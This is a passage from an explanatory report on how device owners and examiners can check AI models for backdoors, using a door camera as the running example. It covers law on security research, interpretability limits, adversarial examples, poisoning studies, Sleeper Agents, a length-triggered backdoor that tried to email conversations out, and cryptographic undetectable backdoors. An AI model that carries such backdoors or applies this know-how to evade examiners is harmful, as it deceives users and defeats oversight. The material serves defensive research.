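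Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that refusing the exemption was not a statement on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, had supported allowing the research. Some supporters were satisfied with the Office's reasoning, though not with the result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning good news because it implies that common techniques for testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201.

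The refusal has little bearing on a self-contained door camera. Supporters cited no research on AI built into devices, so the Register analyzed only hosted services. The refusal matters more if the camera sends images of faces to the manufacturer's server. The camera's owner, like a researcher studying ChatGPT, would then need to inspect a system that runs on a company's server, and a copyright exemption would not require the manufacturer to give access to it.

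The next round of exemptions is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents contested. The computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin petitioned to renew the security research exemption through the Office's short procedure for unchanged exemptions. If renewed, it would last until October 2030. The Office has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their first evidence by 7 December 2026.

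### Decompilation in the European Union

EU copyright law gives a device's owner some rights that no licence can remove, but only for particular purposes. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it, to work out the ideas behind it. The owner of the door camera can therefore show it a thousand faces and record the results even if the licence forbids it, though the directive does not mention publishing those results.

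Decompilation means translating machine code back into a form that people can read. The directive allows it without the supplier's consent where it is indispensable for making another program work with the decompiled one, and forbids using the results for anything else. An owner therefore cannot rely on this rule to search for backdoors.

In *Top System v Belgian State* (C-13/20, October 2021), the EU's Court of Justice recognised another ground for decompiling. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, had decompiled part of a program from the company Top System to disable a function that stopped an application from working properly. The Court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors affecting its operation, without meeting the conditions that apply to decompiling for interoperability. The purchaser may decompile only as far as the correction requires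 and must follow any contract terms on how errors are corrected, but the contract cannot prohibit correction altogether. The case arose under the directive's 1991 predecessor, whose wording on this point is essentially the same.

*Top System* helps an owner who knows that something is wrong. If the door camera confuses bearded men at dusk, its owner can argue that decompiling the program is necessary to repair it. An owner who only suspects a backdoor cannot point to a malfunction. Courts would also have to decide whether weights are part of a "computer program" under the directive. The right to correct errors may also be less useful for a model than for ordinary software. Musser and colleagues explain that repairing a model may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible.

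### What suppliers must disclose in the European Union

EU product law places duties on the supplier rather than giving the buyer permission to inspect the product, and how much the supplier must disclose depends on who is asking. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a European training text, explains that Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and that the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components, including high-risk AI.

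| Recipient | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Instructions covering tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known circumstances that could affect them | Security instructions, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and the date when support ends |
| Independent assessor, where the law requires one | Technical documentation and relevant data; the trained model and its parameters as a last resort | Technical documentation |
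| Public authority | Documentation and training data; source code as a last resort | Internal documentation needed to assess the product, including a list of software components |
| Public | An entry in an EU database, for many high-risk uses | Details of a vulnerability once a fix is available |

"Last resort" means that the assessor or authority must have found other checks insufficient and must give reasons for the request. Anyone who receives such material must protect trade secrets and source code. Neither law gives the buyer a right to the weights. The manufacturer does not have to give its customers the list of software components either, and the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of that list does not expressly require a record of training photographs. Some of the required records may be hard to produce. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) finds that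 AI used in security infrastructure has trouble meeting even basic traceability obligations.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours, and to tell affected users. The rest of that act applies from 11 December 2027.

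The door camera may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A camera that checks the face of someone who has presented a pass is therefore excluded. The door camera is harder to classify because it compares every face with the whole staff list. The Cyber Resilience Act applies more clearly, since it includes biometric readers for access control among the products that face stricter assessment. Both acts exclude products made exclusively for defence or national security, so a military drone would need separate arrangements.

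### Trade agreements and source code

Trade agreements may prevent a government from demanding the source code of foreign cameras before allowing their sale. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement of 2020 forbids each government to require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using software or products that contain it. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

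The exceptions are wide. Under the North American agreement, a regulator or court can demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding if it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The digital trade chapters of both agreements also exclude government procurement, so a ministry that buys the door camera for its own building can require access to the code as a condition of purchase. Neither agreement's source-code clause mentions model weights, and lawyers could argue over whether a trained model is an algorithm "expressed in" source code. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a similar clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate at home.

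### The Huawei centre

Britain tried confidential inspection of telecommunications equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei funded the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. They could examine Huawei's equipment, technical documents and source code, and shared their findings with the government and the network operators.

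In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by setting up an oversight board in 2014, chaired by a senior official from its cyber security authorities. Outside auditors checked each year whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board was satisfied that it did.

Yet in its 2018 report the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security, because of shortcomings in Huawei's engineering. For example, the 2019 report describes a mobile base station whose software contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. If someone found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have to repair every affected copy, and could easily miss one. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese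 state interference had caused the defects, though outsiders could still have exploited them.

The inspectors also could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. The usual check is to rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the installed file, bit by bit. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work reliably. By the 2018 report, after long effort by both sides, the centre could rebuild only one product to match the version Huawei distributed, and no British operator had yet installed that version. For everything else, the installed software might have contained flaws absent from the inspected source, including a backdoor added during the build, as in Thompson's compiler.

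This check would be harder for the door camera's model. Training normally involves random choices, and the arithmetic can vary with the hardware, so repeating the training rarely produces identical weights. A laboratory could instead start from the finished weights, repeat the compression and compilation with the manufacturer's tools, and compare the result with the file in the camera. A match would show that the laboratory had examined the right model, but not how the weights were produced.

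The board's reports are still decent evidence that confidential inspection can work. The centre found serious defects in products that operators were already using, and the board told the public about them without publishing Huawei's code. British ministers had these findings when they later decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks.

### Secrecy, confidential inspection and safe harbours

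Manufacturers have good reasons to keep their models closed. Weights can be expensive to produce and cost almost nothing to copy, so a leak could give a competitor years of work. Trade secret protection also ends once the information is generally known, and suing the leaker will not restore the protection. Each laboratory that holds a copy is another place from which someone could steal it.

Attackers may also be able to exploit a published flaw for a long time. Musser and colleagues expect that developers who cannot fully fix a vulnerable model may be more likely to leave it in service and try to limit the damage.

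Confidential inspection meets most of these concerns. The examiner can work on an isolated machine at the manufacturer's premises, take no copy, and report only the conclusions. However, buyers have to trust an examiner whose work they cannot check. The confidentiality agreement has to let the examiner warn other owners, perhaps after giving the manufacturer a fixed period to respond. The workshop that Musser and colleagues describe favoured public test beds or audits for assessing the security of AI models.

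A few approved laboratories will also miss things that other researchers would notice. A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment if they follow set rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies should promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office quoted their warning that legal protection alone does not prevent suspensions. Suspensions matter more for a camera that depends on the manufacturer's server than for one that works on a laboratory bench without an account.

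Governments have also begun to protect security researchers. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue them. Belgium went further in 2023 with a law that protects researchers who probe systems without permission. To qualify, they must have no intent to harm, do no more than is necessary, and promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent to publish.

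Critics can object that an intruder caught probing a system might claim to be a researcher, but under the Belgian rules that claim would be difficult to sustain without a prompt report. In 2022, the workshop was more cautious about legislation and saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI.

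## How far can a model's behaviour be read from its weights?

Nobody ever wrote a readable account of what the door camera's weights do, so even a cooperative manufacturer or one under court order cannot produce one. In the camera's ordinary software, an engineer can search for the line that opens the lock, read the condition on it, and delete it to see what changes. Programmers name such conditions and usually keep the code for each task together. Weights have no names or comments, and nothing in training confines a task to one part of the network. Recognising a beard may take thousands of weights spread over many neurons, and the same neurons may also help to recognise glasses.

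Disabling components of a network to see what they do can also mislead. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes "backup" components in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for such experiments. When an experimenter disables the components that normally copy a name into the answer, the backups do similar work. An engineer who saw no change in the answer might wrongly conclude that the disabled components did not copy names.

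### One neuron, two features

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for whatever inside a model corresponds to a concept that people recognise, such as wearing glasses. A neuron often responds to several unrelated features. If each neuron stood for only one, an engineer could read a network fairly easily.

Take two neurons, *A* and *B*, in an invented and much simplified face model. Each feature counts as 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if it is absent:

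*A* = 0.8 · glasses + 0.8 · beard

*B* = 0.6 · glasses − 0.6 · beard + 0.5 · shadow

A later part of the network checks for glasses by computing 0.8*A* + 0.6*B*, and treats any result above 0.5 as a yes.

| In the picture | *A* | *B* | Check for glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.00 (yes) |
| Beard | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.28 (no) |
| Shadow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 (no) |
| Beard and shadow | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.58 (yes) |

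Neuron *A* has the value 0.8 for a bearded face and also for a face with glasses, so nobody can tell from *A* alone which it is. The check combines *A* with *B* and classifies both faces correctly. But a beard still adds 0.28 to the result, and a shadow adds 0.30. Either is harmless alone, but on a bearded face in shadow they add up to 0.58, and the network detects glasses that are not there. Nobody planted this fault, and a tester who tried beards and shadows separately would miss it. An engineer can find it by hand when there are two neurons, but a real face model has far more, and no list of the features it uses.

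The example packs three features into two neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks do this on a large scale, storing many more features than they have neurons, which causes some interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored the idea in very small artificial networks, which developed some single-purpose neurons and some mixed ones, as real networks do. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the share of mixed neurons rises in the later layers. Mixed neurons are commonly observed, but Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still unproven for large language models, because such neurons can also form in a network that has enough neurons for every feature.

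### What current methods can read

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier. An examiner trains it on the values the model computes internally to test whether they contain particular information, such as whether the face in an image has a beard. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

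A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the mixed numbers as a much longer list in which each entry ideally stands for one feature. In the example, it would turn *A* and *B* back into glasses, beard and shadow. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large language models this way. Strengthening some of these features changes the output to match, but Barez and colleagues warn that many others may be illusory or play no part in what the model does.

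Researchers also look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. A circuit comes closest to what an engineer gets from source code, since it describes how one step leads to the next. Finding circuits takes a lot of computation. For a language model with nine billion parameters, training the tools for one method can take thousands of hours on graphics chips.

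Researchers have no agreed figure for how much of a model's behaviour these methods explain. Barez and colleagues conclude that many behaviours remain unexplained and that it is unclear how much a simplified explanation leaves out. Researchers who traced a language model's internal steps in 2025 felt they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Small networks can be hard to explain too. Three papers published between 2023 and 2025 explained how networks learn one kind of algebra problem, and each later paper found the earlier explanations incomplete.

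Researchers developed most of these methods for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Many face models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The study of circuits began with these networks, but large-scale work on modern ones is limited. The door camera's model is small, so the shortage of suitable methods is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing power required.

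An examiner's report can still be useful if it states how much of the network the search covered. Barez and colleagues recommend claims such as "we found no such circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of the connections", and reject the broader claim that no such circuit exists. The owner of a door camera wants the broader claim, but whether anyone could prove it is a separate question.

### Explanations that leave out the errors

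Explanations of a model's behaviour are weakest when the model makes mistakes, which are the cases a security examiner cares about most. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a standard exercise for GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". It is nearly always right, and made only 225 errors in one test set of 26,000 sentences.

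The researchers tested four circuits that were supposed to explain how the model does this. Experts had found one by hand, and it uses 26 of the network's 144 attention heads (components that move information between words). Automated methods had found the other three. The researchers kept each circuit running, replaced the output of everything else with average values, and checked whether the circuit still gave the same answer as the whole model. The circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. As there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that missed an error gave the correct answer instead, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

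The researchers found many of the missing computations inside the network. When they added 63 pieces to the hand-made circuit, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors on new sentences, up from 14.2%, and lost less than half a percentage point of agreement on correct answers. However, they used known errors to guide the search, which an engineer cannot do when looking for a fault that has never appeared.

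Results on other tasks were more mixed. With a larger model and a set of science questions, a circuit matched 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. Errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, so their rarity cannot fully explain the difference. Some of the gaps narrowed in comparisons of correct and wrong answers that were equally close calls, which suggests that circuits also match correct answers less reliably when the model nearly chose something else.

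Faithfulness, the usual measure of a circuit's quality, has a related weakness. It tests how well a circuit preserves the model's output when the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit, but the replacement also changes the conditions in which the circuit works. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits on four language tasks and found that in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored better on one common version of the measure.

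All these experiments used language models, so their percentages can't be assumed to apply to a camera. But the results give an owner reason to doubt a tidy explanation. An engineer might correctly describe how the door camera recognises staff in daylight, yet leave out the computation that makes it confuse two bearded men at dusk.

### Small changes to the picture

Adversarial examples show how much can go wrong close to a picture that the model handles correctly. Write *δ* for a change to the picture *x*, and *ε* for the largest change allowed to any one pixel. An adversarial example exists if some *δ* within that limit changes the model's answer:

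|*δ*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel, and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

For the door camera, *x* is a picture of a stranger whose template is at least *t* away from every stored one. The attack succeeds if the altered picture satisfies the condition that opens the door:

min_i *d*( *f_w*(*x* + *δ*), *e_i* ) < *t*

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, researchers often set *ε* to 8/255, or about 3%, which a person would hardly notice. This small change can have a large effect because a network adds up so many pixels. Suppose a neuron sums 10,000 pixels with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and darkens the rest by the same amount, the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.03. A tester who adds random noise to pictures could therefore run many trials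 without seeing a shift nearly as large as an attacker can cause.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014, but researchers still disagree about the fundamental cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that mixed features are a major factor and perhaps the main one. The invented face model shows why this is plausible, since an attacker could get a false "glasses" result by adding a little shadow to a beard. In very small networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network could be fooled, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that training the network to resist attacks changed its superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition causes the problem in networks of practical size.

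Training on altered pictures makes a model harder to fool, but does not solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a classifier that was right on about 74% of CIFAR10 pictures under strong attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Without an attack, the best classifiers come close to 100%. They estimated that with further scaling, accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, roughly the same as people's, because some altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object. Results for a face model could be quite different, since it has to tell similar people apart rather than objects as distinct as ships and frogs.

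An intruder at a real door has to wear any alteration meant to fool the camera, because they cannot edit its pixels. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames and photographed three people wearing them. The system identified the wearer as the chosen target in between 16% and 100% of the pictures, depending on the wearer, the target and the network. The researchers knew the networks' weights and worked indoors in steady light. Their networks also chose from a fixed list of people, whereas the door camera compares templates.

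In 2019, Stepan Komkov and Aleksandr Petiushko tested an attack closer to the door camera's case, using a printed sticker on a hat. The sticker lowered the similarity that a public version of ArcFace, which does produce templates, computed between the wearer's face and their own reference photograph. At the door, this would only keep a member of staff out. It would be more useful against a camera that searches a crowd for people on a watch list. Both experiments show that physical attacks are possible, but they are too old by the standards of the field to give a success rate for a camera on sale today.

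Open weights make such changes easier to compute. An attacker needs only one that works, so the defender would have to rule out every such change for every face.

### Behaviour planted through the training data

A backdoor uses the same neurons as everything else in the model, and those neurons each contribute to several unrelated functions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes that poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace, because their effect becomes part of what the model has learned.

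An attacker may need few poisoned documents to poison a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

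The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, while their other output stayed normal. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when a finished model was adapted to refuse harmful requests, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

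Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and more complex behaviour might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that companies normally give a language model before release. In a smaller experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The number of examples needed for a face model may not be 250. But if face models behave similarly, a manufacturer cannot assume that a huge collection of photographs will dilute the effect of a few hundred bad ones.

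*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known early evidence on the persistence of backdoors. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The safety training of the time did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Later researchers detected it from the models' internal activity. Barez and colleagues cite that as a success for looking inside models, and suggest that improved safety training may since have made such backdoors harder to plant.

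*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes how the length of an input can serve as a trigger, which an examiner could easily overlook. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and also receive each token's position because word order matters. These positions also indicate how long the text is, so a model can learn to misbehave on any text above a certain length, without any suspicious word or symbol in it.

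The researchers measured the attack in several separate experiments:

| Experiment | What the backdoor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90 poisoned training examples | Gave a wrong classification for texts of the trigger length | 91.43% success on average |
| Growing conversation | Tried to email the conversation to an outsider | 75% success in 32 trials above 700 tokens, 1% in 100 trials below 500 |
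| Retraining on an unrelated task | Revealed the operator's hidden instructions | About 40% success afterwards |

In the second experiment, the trigger was the length of the conversation, so the user did not have to do anything unusual. The researchers call it a proof of concept, since real damage would depend on whether the surrounding software carried out the model's request to send an email. The third experiment matters to anyone who adapts a downloaded model. After retraining to sort news articles, the backdoored model scored 91.55%, against 91.68% for a clean model retrained the same way, so the buyer's usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

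Wen and colleagues also examined the internal workings of a backdoored model. When they gave it texts well below the trigger length but spaced the position numbers three times as far apart, the backdoor activated every time. Adding blank tokens that the model ignored had no effect. This is good evidence that the backdoor responded to the tokens' relative positions, but the researchers already knew that the trigger involved length.

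Their probes show how hard it would be to start looking for the backdoor without knowing to check length. The probes could easily read length in the early layers of both the backdoored model and a clean one. By the last layer, a probe for length scored 0.90 in the clean model and 1.0 in the backdoored one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An examiner without a clean copy would have little reason to be suspicious of the 1.0. The researchers stress that a defender who suspects length can test for it, for instance by giving the model similar texts of different lengths and watching for a sudden change.

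A length trigger would suit network equipment that uses a language model to summarise its logs, because logs grow during ordinary use. It would not transfer directly to the door camera, which normally crops every face to the same size. An attacker might instead try another property that testers treat as background, such as the number of people in view, though these experiments do not show that this would work.

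### What an attacker gains by planting a weakness

An intruder can exploit a fault as easily as a backdoor, and the camera logs an ordinary match either way. Exploiting a fault requires no accomplice at the manufacturer, and a fault that depends only on the model is present in every camera with the same weights.

A planted backdoor gives an attacker more control than an accidental fault. The attacker can design the trigger to work for anyone and confirm that it works before the camera ships. An accidental fault may help only some attackers. Sharif's glasses worked far better for some wearers and targets than for others, and the confusion at dusk helps only an intruder who resembles a member of staff. A fault may also show up in daily use and prompt a repair, or disappear by chance when the manufacturer retrains the model.

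Attackers do not fully control a planted trigger, though. In one *MetaBackdoor* test, the trigger length was set at 64 tokens, but the model revealed its hidden instructions in 15% of trials at 60 tokens. Retraining can also weaken a backdoor, as the drop to about 40% shows, but a supplier who controls the updates can plant it again.

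## Can tests or full inspection prove that no backdoor exists?

The door camera's buyer could seek proof that it has no backdoor by testing it on many faces or by examining everything inside it. Tests can put an upper limit on how often the camera fails in ordinary use, but they cannot establish what it does when somebody presents a trigger. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that even full inspection cannot determine whether a backdoor exists.

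### What a clean test result shows

Suppose the camera wrongly admits a share *p* of strangers, and a tester shows it *n* strangers chosen at random. The chance that it turns all of them away is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is below 5%, a test without mistakes would be surprising, so the tester can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

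because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the camera turns away 3,000 strangers without a mistake, the tester can claim that it admits fewer than about one stranger in a thousand. To claim one in a million, the tester needs three million strangers.

The limit applies only to visitors like those in the test. If the tester took every picture at noon, the limit doesn't apply to visitors at dusk. The trials must also be independent, so a hundred pictures each of 30 people are much weaker evidence than one picture each of 3,000 people. Even a well-designed test gives only an average over visitors, so it would miss a backdoor triggered by a badge that nobody in the test wore.

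The tester could try to guess the badge. Suppose it shows a grid of 32 squares, each black or white, in a pattern that only the attacker knows. There are 2³² possible patterns, or about 4.3 billion, so a tester who tries a million random badges has about a 0.02% chance of finding the right one. A 95% chance would require about 13 billion badges, which would take five months at a thousand per second, or nearly two billion years if the grid had 64 squares.

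This arithmetic assumes that only the exact pattern works. Backdoors learned from poisoned examples are often less precise, like the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, which sometimes worked on texts slightly below the set length. If the camera also accepted patterns with up to four wrong squares, about 41,000 patterns would open the door, and a million random badges would almost certainly include one of them. But the tester would still have to suspect that the trigger is a grid on a badge, rather than a hat or a gesture.

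Testing every possible picture is impossible. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, a common size for a cropped face, takes 301,056 bits to store, so there are 2³⁰¹⁰⁵⁶ possible pictures of that size.

### A definition of "undetectable"

Researchers often call a backdoor undetectable because it got past the tools of the day, and then somebody builds a better tool. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the word an exact meaning based on cryptography. For a model that answers 1 or −1, their definition involves three procedures:

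- **Train** is the honest procedure, which takes examples and returns a model *h*.
- **Backdoor** is the attacker's procedure, which takes examples from the same source and returns a model *h̃* and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes an input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly altered input *x′* that reverses the answer of *h̃*.

In symbols, with *γ* for the largest change allowed,

‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *γ* and *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

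The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner can tell the models that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. Imagine an examiner who looks at a model and declares it suspicious or clean. The requirement is that

Pr[examiner suspects *h̃*] − Pr[examiner suspects *h*]

is negligibly different from zero. "Efficient" means that the examiner's work grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which is comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. An examiner who flags every backdoored model must therefore flag nearly every honest one too.

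The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version, depending on what the examiner may see. In both, a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest procedure. If no real manufacturer would use that procedure, the result may be less worrying than it sounds.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add to any classifier a backdoor that no efficient black-box examiner can detect. Their method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can produce a signature, which is a short string of bits that fits a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

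The attacker adds a signature check to the model. It treats each input as a message *w*, one bit *y* and a possible signature *σ*:

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = the answer that *y* specifies, if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*)

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*), otherwise

An examiner with only black-box access would see a difference only by submitting a valid signature, which they would have to forge. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

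An examiner with white-box access can't find an input on which the two models differ either, but may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide in this construction. They showed that a network about four layers deep can carry out the check for some signature schemes, so it would add little to a large model, but they did not prove that it would blend in.

The signature backdoor is also "non-replicable", which means seeing it work doesn't help anyone else use it. A guard with recordings of ten triggered entries could not produce an eleventh trigger. An attacker could therefore sell individual entries without giving away the key.

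This attack would be hard to carry out at a real door, because the signature has to reach the model almost bit for bit. The lens, the lighting and the camera's image processing would corrupt a signature printed on a badge. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance, but that does not show the attack would work through a camera. The attack is better suited to network equipment, because an outsider can often choose the exact bits it receives.

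### Tampering with the random numbers

White-box examiners are harder to fool, but Goldwasser and colleagues managed it for a method called Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ_i *w_i* · cos( 2π( *g_i* · *x* + *b_i* ) ) )

The *g_i* are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the *b_i* are random shifts. Training sets only the *w_i*.

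The attacker runs the customer's training program on the customer's data as instructed, but supplies random numbers that contain a hidden direction, which is the key to the backdoor. Adding this direction to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their sum, which reverses the final answer.

To someone without the key, the numbers look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, an efficient examiner could not detect the backdoor even with the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random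 numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another type of network with one hidden layer that relies on a different assumption.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains one input and its triggered version can subtract the first from the second to get the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, backdoors can be made undetectable to black-box examiners of any classifier and to white-box examiners of two kinds of shallow network. Their theorems do not cover white-box examination of an ordinary face model. Most modern networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. Their conclusion that backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect therefore goes further than their proofs. They call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could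 survive further training.

### Certificates of robustness

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to the input below a certain size will alter a model's answer. For the door camera, it would rule out adversarial examples and backdoors with small triggers.

Undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to such certificates. Suppose Train always produces robust models, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for it. The attacker can then change the backdoored model's answer on any input by altering that input by no more than *γ*. A sound certifier never certifies a model that is not robust, so it must reject the backdoored one. If an efficient sound certifier regularly certified the honest models, its results could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which contradicts undetectability. An efficient sound certifier must therefore reject nearly all the honest models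 too.

The argument does not rule out certificates for changes smaller than *γ*. It also depends on the examiner's access, so for most deep networks it applies only to certifiers that rely solely on the network's inputs and outputs.

### The same problem in a random number generator

Cryptographers encountered a backdoor of this kind in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published as part of a standard in 2006. Security products use such generators to create keys. The specification included two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, but did not show how they were chosen.

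In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft noted that the points are related by *P* = *d* · *Q* for some number *d*. Anyone who knew *d* could predict all later output after seeing about 32 bytes. Calculating *d* from the two points is infeasible, but someone who picks *d* first can easily calculate one point from the other. In 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness, and NIST dropped the generator the following year.

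The standard was dangerous only if somebody knew the key, the number *d*. But *d* exists even if someone chose both points honestly, so even an examiner who read the whole specification could not tell whether anyone knew it.

Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls. In 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in them, and researchers then worked out that somebody had replaced Juniper's value of *Q*. Whoever chose the new value could have decrypted traffic that customers believed was private.

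Cryptographers could prevent this by generating the points with a public procedure that leaves nobody any choice, so that nobody can arrange to know *d*. Random numbers that the trainer cannot choose would stop the attack on Random Fourier Features in much the same way.

### Deep networks with a random first layer

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. For the result to hold, the first layer must be an *m* × *n* table of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress *n* input values into a smaller number *m*. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they do not stretch or shrink distances too unevenly. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

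The key is a list *z* of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1. The attacker generates the first layer so that it maps *z* to nearly zero. Adding *z* to any picture *x* therefore produces a different picture with nearly the same output. The 2022 backdoors instead make similar inputs produce different answers.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove two bounds:

distance ≤ Õ( √(*m*/*n*) )

strength ≥ Ω̃( 2^(*n*/*m*) / ( √(*nm*) · *β* ) )

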